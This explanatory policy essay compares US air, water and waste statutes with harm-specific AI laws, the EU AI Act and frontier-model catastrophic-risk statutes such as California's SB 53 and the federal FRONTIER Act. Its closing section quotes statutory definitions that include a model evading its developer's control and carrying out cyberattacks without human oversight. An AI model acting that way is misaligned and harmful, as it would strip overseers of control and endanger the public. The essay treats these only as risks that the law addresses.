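# Can harm-specific laws keep pace with general-purpose AI? The record of air, water and waste statutes

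## How pollution laws and AI laws came to be written one harm at a time

Most laws on artificial intelligence apply to one harm or one use. For example, a legislature requires a label on advertisements that feature computer-generated actors, or limits what a chatbot may tell a child, and leaves the software's other uses to other statutes or to none. Yet the leading AI companies increasingly sell a single model that writes code, answers medical questions, screens job applicants and keeps lonely people company. Legislators and scholars disagree about whether harm-specific laws can keep up with such models, and about what should supplement or replace those laws if they cannot.

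Pollution law is relevant to the dispute because governments faced a similar choice half a century ago and tried more than one answer. A factory, like a general-purpose model, is one source with many outlets. The United States regulated the outlets separately, under different statutes for air, water and waste. Several other governments, most of them European, later adopted integrated permits, each setting conditions for all of a plant's releases. Both approaches have left decades of records. The parallel is weak in one respect. Matter is conserved, so a tonne of sulphur kept out of the air has to end up somewhere, but no law of nature makes a harm blocked in one AI product reappear in another.

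### The American pollution statutes

Until 1970 cities and states did most of the pollution control in the United States, and federal laws had developed separately for each medium (air, water or land). *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (Layzer and Rinfret, 2019) traces their history. Congress passed a Federal Water Pollution Control Act in 1948. That same year a toxic smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed 20 people and sickened almost 6,000. After similar episodes in London and Los Angeles, Congress authorised federal research on air pollution in 1955. In November 1962 a four-day inversion, a layer of warm air that traps smoke near the ground, settled over New York and is believed to have killed 80 people. The Clean Air Act followed in 1963. Congress amended the water law separately, in 1961, 1965 and 1966.

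On 29 April 1970, a week after the first Earth Day, the President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization told President Richard Nixon that this division made little sense. The *Ash Council Memo* (1970), named after the council's chairman, Roy Ash, pointed out that one plant may pollute the air with smoke, the land with solid waste and a river with chemicals. Cleaning the smoke may leave solid waste that then pollutes land or water. Because several departments each dealt with one part of this, the council saw "a certain Federally-sponsored irrationality" in the result. It recommended a single new agency and advised against dividing it internally by air, water and land.

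Nixon adopted the argument and much of its wording in his message to Congress of 9 July 1970 proposing the Environmental Protection Agency. In the condensed text in EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), he called the environment "a single, interrelated system" and complained that the government's environmental work had "grown up piecemeal over the years". He wanted officials to follow a pollutant through the whole ecological chain, add up people's total exposure to it, and intervene where it would do the most good.

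Nixon, however, sent Congress a reorganisation plan that left the statutes unchanged. It transferred to the new agency functions that the Interior, Agriculture and Health departments, among others, held under existing law, such as water quality under the water pollution act and pesticide registration under the pesticide act. Nixon allowed that "supplementary legislation" might be necessary, but he preferred to go one step at a time and avoid what he called "organizational indigestion". The agency opened in December 1970.

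New laws came quickly, and most kept the old division between air, water and waste. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, the 1972 water law now known as the Clean Water Act, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which governs waste. The Toxic Substances Control Act, also of 1976, is a partial exception because it regulates chemicals as products, wherever they later travel. Haste was part of the reason for this pattern. Layzer and Rinfret describe politicians competing for credit amid intense public concern, with solutions that reflected the longstanding agendas of key members of Congress. Those members also wanted to correct the recent failure of the Air Quality Act of 1967, which had no deadlines or penalties. By 1970 no state had adopted a complete set of standards for any pollutant. A strict law for one medium was a large improvement on that, whatever its effects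 on the other two.

The arrangement lasted. *Environmental Law Outside the Canon* (Aagaard, 2014) counts the air, water and waste acts, with the later law on cleaning up contaminated sites, as the four major anti-pollution statutes still central to American environmental law. Aagaard credits the early statutes with some dramatic reductions in pollution. He also notes that, as of 2014, Congress had passed no major environmental statute since amending the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency has therefore always administered laws that treat the environment as several systems.

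### Terms

A single-medium statute is a pollution law that covers releases to only one of air, water or land. The Clean Air Act is the standard example. Cross-media transfer occurs when controls on one medium move a pollutant into another, as when a plant buries the soot it filters from its chimney.

The nearest equivalent in AI law is the harm-specific statute, whose duties apply only to the harms or uses it lists. Such a statute may be strict and may list several harms, but it is still harm-specific if a company that avoids everything on the list has no other duties under it.

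A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The same model may run a tutoring service, a hiring tool and a companion app. A law on hiring tools will apply to the hiring tool but usually not to the underlying model.

Emergent and catastrophic risks are easily confused. An emergent risk comes from a capability or behaviour that nobody foresaw when the law was written. In American laws on the most advanced models, a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large property loss caused in ways that the law lists; elsewhere the phrase covers any risk of harm on that scale. A risk can be one without being the other. If a widely used model began to give slightly wrong drug doses, but only to people who wrote in one particular language, the harm would be emergent and serious for those people, but far from catastrophic. Help with building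 a biological weapon would be catastrophic but not emergent, because legislators have foreseen it for years. The distinction matters because a law that deals well with large, foreseen dangers may do nothing about small, unforeseen ones.

Pollution regulators faced emergent harms early. The President's Advisory Council on Executive Organization told Nixon that Americans were creating 400 to 500 new chemicals a year, many of them toxic, and that nobody could reliably predict where or how they would turn up in the environment.

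A statute can also omit a harm that legislators knew about, because they lacked the votes or evidence to include it. Such an omission is a gap in the statute's list of harms, but the risk is not emergent.

### AI laws in the American states

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, and the laws fall roughly into four types.

- Laws on content and impersonation restrict what people may make or publish with AI. A New York law of 2025, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, compare with a similar Californian bill, requires advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers.
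- Laws on automated decisions govern software that helps to decide what happens to a person; Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts at least six new ones on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of the year.
- Laws on chatbots and minors require warnings that a chatbot is not human, along with precautions against self-harm and sexual content.
- Laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds in California, New York and Illinois, put duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting on the companies that train the most powerful systems.

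The number of state AI bills has risen steeply. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker maintained by the legislative monitoring firm MultiState, shows fewer than 200 in 2023. In 2024 legislators in 45 states introduced 635 and enacted 99. In 2025 legislators in all 50 states introduced 1,208 and enacted 145, about one in eight. The best figure for 2026 comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs. It counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025.

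The two series give different totals for 2025, so they can't be read as one continuous series. MultiState's broad definition includes study committees, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The firm warns in *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) that most state AI laws enacted so far either have little substance or place no mandate on anyone who develops or deploys a model. The totals are therefore a fair measure of legislators' interest but a poor measure of how much conduct the states now regulate.

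Substantive state AI laws have been getting narrower. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that proposals covering many sectors, already uncommon, became even rarer in 2026, while states wrote separate bills for health care, mental health and employment. Colorado heavily cut back its wide-ranging 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. Meanwhile, chatbot laws became more common. Two states, both under Democratic control, enacted them in 2025. Another fourteen such laws had passed by July 2026, eight of them in states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

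Federal politics probably contributed to this. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", but it named child safety among the subjects that federal law should leave to the states. Brennen thinks the order may have helped to steer legislators towards such subjects, though he adds that these subjects would have drawn attention anyway. In a report summarised by Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a trade association objects to inconsistent definitions and duties from state to state, while its policy director asks for "targeted, practical safeguards" within a consistent national approach.

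The separation is visible even within a single state. A list of legislation that the Governor of California (2025) issued on 13 October 2025 has separate entries for AI transparency, age signals in apps, large AI developers and companion chatbots.

### California's companion chatbot law

The last of those entries, SB 243, is short enough to show in full how a harm-specific statute works, and later states copied much of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations.

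The law excludes three kinds of bot. The first is a bot used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help. The second is a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship with the user nor tends to stir the user's emotions.

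Some duties protect every user. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

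An operator that knows a user is a minor has further duties. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, in long conversations, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and legal fees.

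Four things trigger SB 243's duties: mistaking a machine for a person, suicide and self-harm, sexual material reaching minors, and very long sessions by minors. A companion chatbot that persuaded a lonely adult to empty a savings account would break none of these rules, provided that the adult knew it was a machine. Fraud or consumer protection law might still apply, and SB 243 expressly leaves duties under other laws intact. Coverage also depends on the product, so the same model is covered when one company offers it as a companion but not when another uses it solely to answer questions about parcels.

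Within a year, California's legislature passed two bills amending the law, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 10 September 2026. The more substantial bill, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager. He died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. As with Donora and the New York inversion, the public could attribute deaths to one identifiable cause, and a law about that cause followed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported SB 1119.

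SB 1119 replaces the duties that applied only when an operator knew a user was a minor with broader ones. The main change, according to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026), is that from July 2027 operators must assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, including a summary of any evaluation for each "covered harm", and must undergo independent child safety audits. The sponsors' summary, in California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, gives a longer list of outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. The list still includes self-harm and sexual material, and it adds romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that cuts children off from family and friends. The amended law places much heavier duties on operators and, unlike SB 243, requires them to look for harm before release,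 but it still covers one kind of product and one group of users.

### The two parts of the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to regulate both uses and models in one statute. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists regulated uses and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

The list sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans some outright, including certain forms of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. It allows a longer set of "high-risk" uses under conditions, including tools for sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness, marking students' work and assisting police or border officials. Companies that supply these tools must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. A system whose use is not on the list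 has few obligations under this part of the Act, however capable the model behind it.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models places duties on the company that provides the model, whatever its customers build with it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the European Parliament and the member states added it before adoption. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with some relief for open-source models.

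Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. In pollution-law terms, the Act has rules for particular outlets and some rules for the plant, but it does not require a single permit for everything the plant releases.

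### Three positions

Defenders of harm-specific laws would keep the present approach, enforce it properly and amend the lists as new harms are discovered. Others would keep those laws and add a statute on catastrophic risk for the few companies that train the most powerful models. A third group would regulate at the source, holding the developer of a general-purpose model to a single set of rules for all the harms the model can cause, including those that no legislature has yet listed.

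## The case for laws aimed at specific harms and uses

No government has one regulator for every decision that people make. A medical board deals with a careless doctor and a financial regulator with a dishonest lender, because the two do different kinds of damage and spotting each kind takes different knowledge. The Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023) applies the same reasoning to software. The think tank adds that the United States never set up an internet agency or required online businesses to get a licence from one, and that existing regulators adapted to the new risks instead.

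Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* describes three U.S. administrations that regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They followed a Stanford University expert panel, which thought it misguided to regulate AI in general when nobody could define it clearly. Defenders of this approach make four main arguments, about fair notice, use, existing law and expertise.

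### Fair notice

When a law names a specific harm, people can tell what they must not do and a court can check whether they did it. California's companion chatbot law, for example, requires a reminder to minors at least every three hours. An inspector can test this by opening an account as a fifteen-year-old and chatting long enough to see whether the reminder appears. A duty to keep a model "safe" is much harder to apply, because the company cannot be sure in advance what would satisfy it and the prosecutor has to argue afterwards about what it required. American courts can also strike down a penal law that is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

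The Trump administration raised a similar worry about child safety rules in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. It asked legislators to avoid open-ended liability and ambiguous standards about permissible content, because both invite excessive litigation.

Some defenders would go further and write laws that name only the harm, without mentioning AI. Joshua Landau, a lawyer at the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said at a 2023 Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that separate rules for crimes committed with AI and crimes committed by people would create loopholes (Broadband Breakfast, 2023). By that standard, many of the new state laws are badly drafted. New York, for example, requires advertisers to disclose a synthetic performer but not a human actor transformed by make-up. Defenders of harm-specific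 laws are therefore divided between those who want more AI statutes with narrow lists and those who want hardly any AI statutes.

### Harm depends on use

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest academic argument for regulating use. It begins with older systems, each built for one task such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants. Those systems all help make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and one set of rules can reasonably cover them.

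A general-purpose model has no such common purpose. A children's story it writes may contain unsuitable material or infringe other authors' rights, a legal document may contain invented citations or leak client secrets, and software may have security flaws. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each use worrying and rely on what all the uses share, mostly technical measurements such as the amount of computing used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

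A computing threshold may miss a bot that spreads false news but uses little computing, and catch a harmless climate model. It also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Companies may also redesign their products to fall outside the legal definition. Wang and colleagues give an example from European farming, where legislation singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

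General-purpose models are also harder to test. To test a loan-scoring system, an evaluator can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count the system's errors on them. Nobody can do that for every task a general-purpose model might perform, and the model's behaviour changes when a customer retrains it or writes new instructions for it. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that a developer can learn much about real harms by examining the model alone before release. They criticise SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, for requiring developers to carry out such examinations.

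On this view, the hospital or employer that uses a model is a better target for regulation than the company that trained it, because it knows who will be affected. But it often cannot see inside the model or change it. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that the few companies training the largest models keep control of the core components and have great power over everyone who builds on them. They do not want those companies exempted from responsibility. The case for regulating uses is also stronger for some dangers than others. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on whom it describes and who reads it, but working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any setting.

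### Existing law and the people who apply it

Much of the conduct that people fear from AI is already illegal. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to trick his grandparents out of money commits fraud, and an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law, whatever software either of them used. Product safety law covers a toy with a chatbot inside. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network commits the same computer crime as someone who types the commands by hand.

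American agencies have acted on this basis. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must still give specific reasons for refusing credit when a complex algorithm makes the decision, a duty that dates from the 1970s. A 2023 opinion article in The Hill lists the Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as agencies that had discovered they already had powers over AI. The article suggested that a large body of AI law already existed, although nobody had yet mapped it, and that new legislation might duplicate or contradict it.

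Old laws fit some cases better than others. Computer crime statutes, for example, usually depend on what a person intended, which makes them hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

One argument for harm-specific laws is that existing officials already have the relevant expertise. After a 2023 Senate hearing at which witnesses called for a new AI agency, another opinion article in The Hill proposed making "every agency an AI agency", arguing that railway regulators, for example, already know railways. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about legal traditions. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out tests for originality and fair use, while specialists who guard against biological and nuclear weapons rely on precaution and control of materials. A single AI policy could easily sideline both groups.

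The case for harm-specific laws is also practical. The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* warns that an agency with power over all uses of AI would in effect regulate the whole economy, and might come to serve the companies it supervised. A 2024 commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations observes that a new regulatory process would be open to legal challenge, especially after the Supreme Court's decision that year to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Existing powers are a safer foundation. These arguments do not show that existing regulators have enough staff who understand AI, since a regulator that knows railways well may not know how a language model fails.

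### Resilience and reform

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), an essay announcing a new research organisation, is partly about that weakness. A year earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI should be seen as a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform a society without being a new species.

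The 2026 essay sorts opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and the habits of organisations, that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because these critics also treat the pace of AI research as what matters, and want to slow it. People in the opposite corner regard existing institutions as fixed and want the technology adapted to fit them. The three authors take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

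Two of their conclusions support the case for regulating use. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they look for defences beyond training models to behave well and restricting who can have them. They call resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of those defences. A hospital that has patched its software and kept good backups has some protection whichever model an attacker uses. A rule that binds only the leading developers does not cover models released by anyone else.

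The authors do not defend present institutions as they stand, however. They accept that AI may discover drugs quickly while clinical trials continue to take years, and they ask whether simulation could replace some tests and how regulators might work differently. A government that only told its existing agencies to carry on would be following just part of their advice.

### The approach in Washington and London

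The White House adopted much of the case for use-based regulation in its recommendations of 20 March 2026. It asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. General fraud, consumer protection and child protection laws would still apply to both developers and users. States could not unduly restrict people from using AI to do what they may lawfully do without it. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses the recommendation against a new regulator.

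The rest of the document mostly takes up harms one at a time, including sexual exploitation of minors, scams against the elderly and unauthorised copies of a person's voice. For the most advanced models, it instead recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. The document thus acknowledges that some risks do not belong to any sector, but it would place no duty on developers.

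The recommendations have no legal force by themselves. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, stressed that Congress would have to act and that support for the proposal to displace many state laws would be hard to win.

Britain has no general AI statute either. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the areas of law the government relies on. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected this approach as inadequate. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single AI regulator able to enforce it.

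Ministers replied on 20 November by stressing the role of the specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree the principles in November 2027. He has given no timetable for a bill.

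The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was firmer on 6 December. In EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), he defends the sector-based system by pointing to Britain's dependence on the most advanced American models. He said a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive because Britain might lose access to them. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) sets his remarks beside those of the head of MI6, who had just called for testing before release to become normal. Reynolds's argument rests on Britain's weak bargaining position and would apply equally to a good or bad law, so it lends little support to the claim that sector regulators would regulate AI better.

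British practice is also less purely sector-based than Reynolds describes. The AI Security Institute examines the most advanced models whatever their eventual use. It has early access to American systems, and officials fear that a new regulator could end that access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In September, a government spokesperson had said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient".

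### Three conditions for regulating the technology

Wang and colleagues do not rule out laws on the technology itself. They distinguish technology-neutral rules, which govern an activity or its consequences whatever tool people use, from technology-specific rules, which govern how a tool is built or configured. They would accept a technical measure as the basis for regulation only when three conditions hold together:

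1. Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the existence or configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh the harm it may do.

Nuclear power illustrates the first condition. Because a meltdown does such lasting damage, governments control access to nuclear materials and prescribe how plants must run, rather than waiting to punish the operator afterward. For the second, the authors discuss sexual images of real people made without their consent. The harm is well documented, and image generators make such pictures cheap and quick to produce, so a law might require the generators to have filters in addition to punishing those who make the pictures. Their example of the third is facial recognition, which some American cities and states have banned officials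 from using because they decided that its dangers outweigh its uses.

Opponents of a single regime for all AI harms can cite these conditions, because each risk has to meet them separately. Discrimination in hiring would usually fail the first condition, because existing law can already be enforced against the employer, and most libel would fail it for the same reason. A regime that imposed technical rules on developers for every kind of harm would therefore include many rules that the conditions do not justify.

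Supporters of a statute on catastrophic risk can rely on the same list. Wang and colleagues say that the danger of a model helping to start a pandemic, or of people losing control of an advanced system, calls for technology-specific rules in advance, because a remedy after the event may come too late. Yet their explanation of the second condition requires harms to be "evidence-based", and they concede that catastrophic harms have little or no history for estimating their probability. Someone who thinks such dangers are speculative could therefore accept all three conditions and still oppose the statute.

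Emergent risks are the hardest to regulate under these conditions, because nobody can show that a harm is severe and plausible before anyone has thought of it. A legislature that followed the conditions strictly could never regulate unforeseen harms in advance.

### What the Clean Air Act achieved

The best historical evidence for narrow laws is the improvement in American air quality. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency sets a maximum concentration for each of a few common pollutants, and each state must write a plan for meeting those limits. Areas that exceed a limit face stricter controls on their factories. The law also limits emissions from new vehicles and new industrial plants.

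According to the agency, combined emissions of the common pollutants and the chemicals that form them fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. Most of the 1970 total by weight was carbon monoxide, largely from vehicles, so the decline reflects cleaner engines more than anything else.

Some of that fall would have happened anyway, as industries modernised or moved abroad. In a 1997 study for Congress, the agency used a model to estimate that sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990 were about 40 per cent lower, and lead emissions 99 per cent lower, than they would have been under the controls of 1970. The agency was assessing its own programme, but independent economists have also found large effects. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone compared counties just above the federal limit for airborne particles with counties just below it. Between 1971 and 1972, both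 particle pollution and infant deaths fell more sharply in the counties above the limit, which faced stricter rules. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2008 although output rose, and they attributed most of the fall to environmental regulation.

The evidence is less favourable for sulphur dioxide. In a separate 2004 paper, Greenstone found that placing a county in the stricter category played only a minor part in the roughly 80 per cent decline over three decades. But he was testing one mechanism in the law, and other provisions, including the limits on new plants, may have contributed more.

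All these studies measure pollutants in the air or leaving the chimney, and none tracks the pollutants that filters captured. Within that limit, they are strong evidence that a statute with a short list of pollutants, numerical limits and deadlines can work for decades. How well this approach would work for AI depends partly on how well AI's harms can be measured. A rooftop monitor can measure sulphur dioxide, but no instrument can measure emotional manipulation by a chatbot in a comparable way.

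The Act also lends less support to the argument that law should target the user. For cars, Congress targeted specific pollutants but put the main duty on manufacturers. In 1970 it told them to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new models by 90 per cent, though it later postponed the deadline. The Act also provided for transport controls in state plans, but the manufacturers' duty did not depend on how anyone drove.

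### Conduct before deployment

Critics of use-based law object that it applies too late. If duties arise only when someone deploys a model for a listed use, they do not cover the months in which a company trains the model, tries it out internally and decides whether to release it. Defenders reply that the prospect of liability affects what the company does during those months, because a company that expects to pay for harm later has a reason to prevent it.

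The reply depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw that has a one in a hundred chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a developer certain to pay in full would gain from any repair that costs less than that. If the victims could prove their case only one time in five, the developer's expected bill would be $1 million, and it would lose money by making a $2 million repair. Very large harms also weaken the incentive, because a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, even if it is certain to lose in court.

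Wang and colleagues give reasons to expect that victims' claims against the original developer will often fail. Courts usually limit liability to harms that the defendant could have foreseen, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. A component supplier is normally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. When a customer has retrained a model, judges may struggle to determine which company caused the fault, and the expense of finding out will deter some claims. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain liability among the problems with existing protections.

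The White House's recommendations would further narrow developers' incentive to be careful by stopping states from penalising them for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Someone defrauded with a model's help could still pursue the swindler, but a state could not use the threat of penalties for such frauds to make the developer more careful. The administration wants to regulate AI through general law, yet its recommendations would remove part of the deterrent that the case for that approach relies on.

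Defenders have a better answer in laws that name a harm and also require companies to act before release. California's 2026 amendments require operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to minors before launching a new product. But this duty applies to products, so it does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory.

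## The case for adding a statute on catastrophic risk

Unlike the chatbot laws, California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. The law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to assess whether their internal use of a model could lead to a catastrophe. They must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and a bill in Congress would create a federal version.

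Supporters of a statute on catastrophic risk would leave fraud, discrimination and most other harms to general law and harm-specific statutes. The new statute would cover only the few harms too large to correct afterwards, such as an engineered epidemic. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent harm on that scale, so the law has to require precautions.

### Supporters and their reasons

The California legislature gave its reasons in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that advanced systems built without enough care could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough for the public to judge the danger, so the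 legislature made reporting compulsory. It also wanted to spare smaller companies the burden.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the California Legislature's analysis lists three groups behind it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Governor Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In Illinois, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that governments had neither banned those technologies nor left them alone, but had built safeguards so that people could trust them.

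The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has supporters in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and its cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. Franklin argues that not every developer needs the same regulation.

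These statutes are written to add to existing law. The duties in New York's statute are "cumulative" with those under other laws. The FRONTIER Act would preserve general laws, state rules on how businesses use AI, and laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But it would displace the three states' own frontier laws.

### The definition in the FRONTIER Act

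In all four texts, the definition of catastrophic risk largely determines which dangers a developer must look for. The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework need not cover a danger outside the definition, however serious. Some duties are wider, such as the requirement that every frontier developer publish a model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on them, before releasing it.

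The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its storage, use or release, will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size. The model need not be the main cause. For example, it could contribute materially if a terrorist group bought its own chemicals and laboratory equipment but relied on the model for a crucial step.

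The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could predict. It does not exclude every emergent risk, because a danger unknown to Congress when it passed the law might be foreseeable to a developer two years later. That danger would still have to meet the rest of the definition.

To count, the harm must kill or seriously injure at least 51 people, or cause property losses or damage above $1 billion. Property may be intangible, such as data, but a fall in share value does not count under the bill or the California and New York laws.

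All of the harm must come from "a single incident", which the bill does not define. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that this requirement was missing from the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June as part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft, so the sponsors narrowed this part of the definition within about seven weeks.

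The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help that is "not publicly available" with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or intervention, or doing something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

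Theft includes obtaining someone's property by lying to them (theft by false pretence). The clause on evading control is the most open-ended of the three because it does not specify what the model does after it evades control. The clause would cover a runaway model that shut down a water system, even if no legislator had thought of water systems.

Finally, the bill excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information a model provides that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The second is risk from the federal government's lawful activity, which would include a lawful military operation using a model. The third is the risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

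### The three state laws

California's definition came first, and New York and Illinois copied it. A briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three versions "virtually identical". The table compares them with the federal bill. The state texts come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (which contains the amended RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

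| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Federal: FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Bill introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same | Same | Same |
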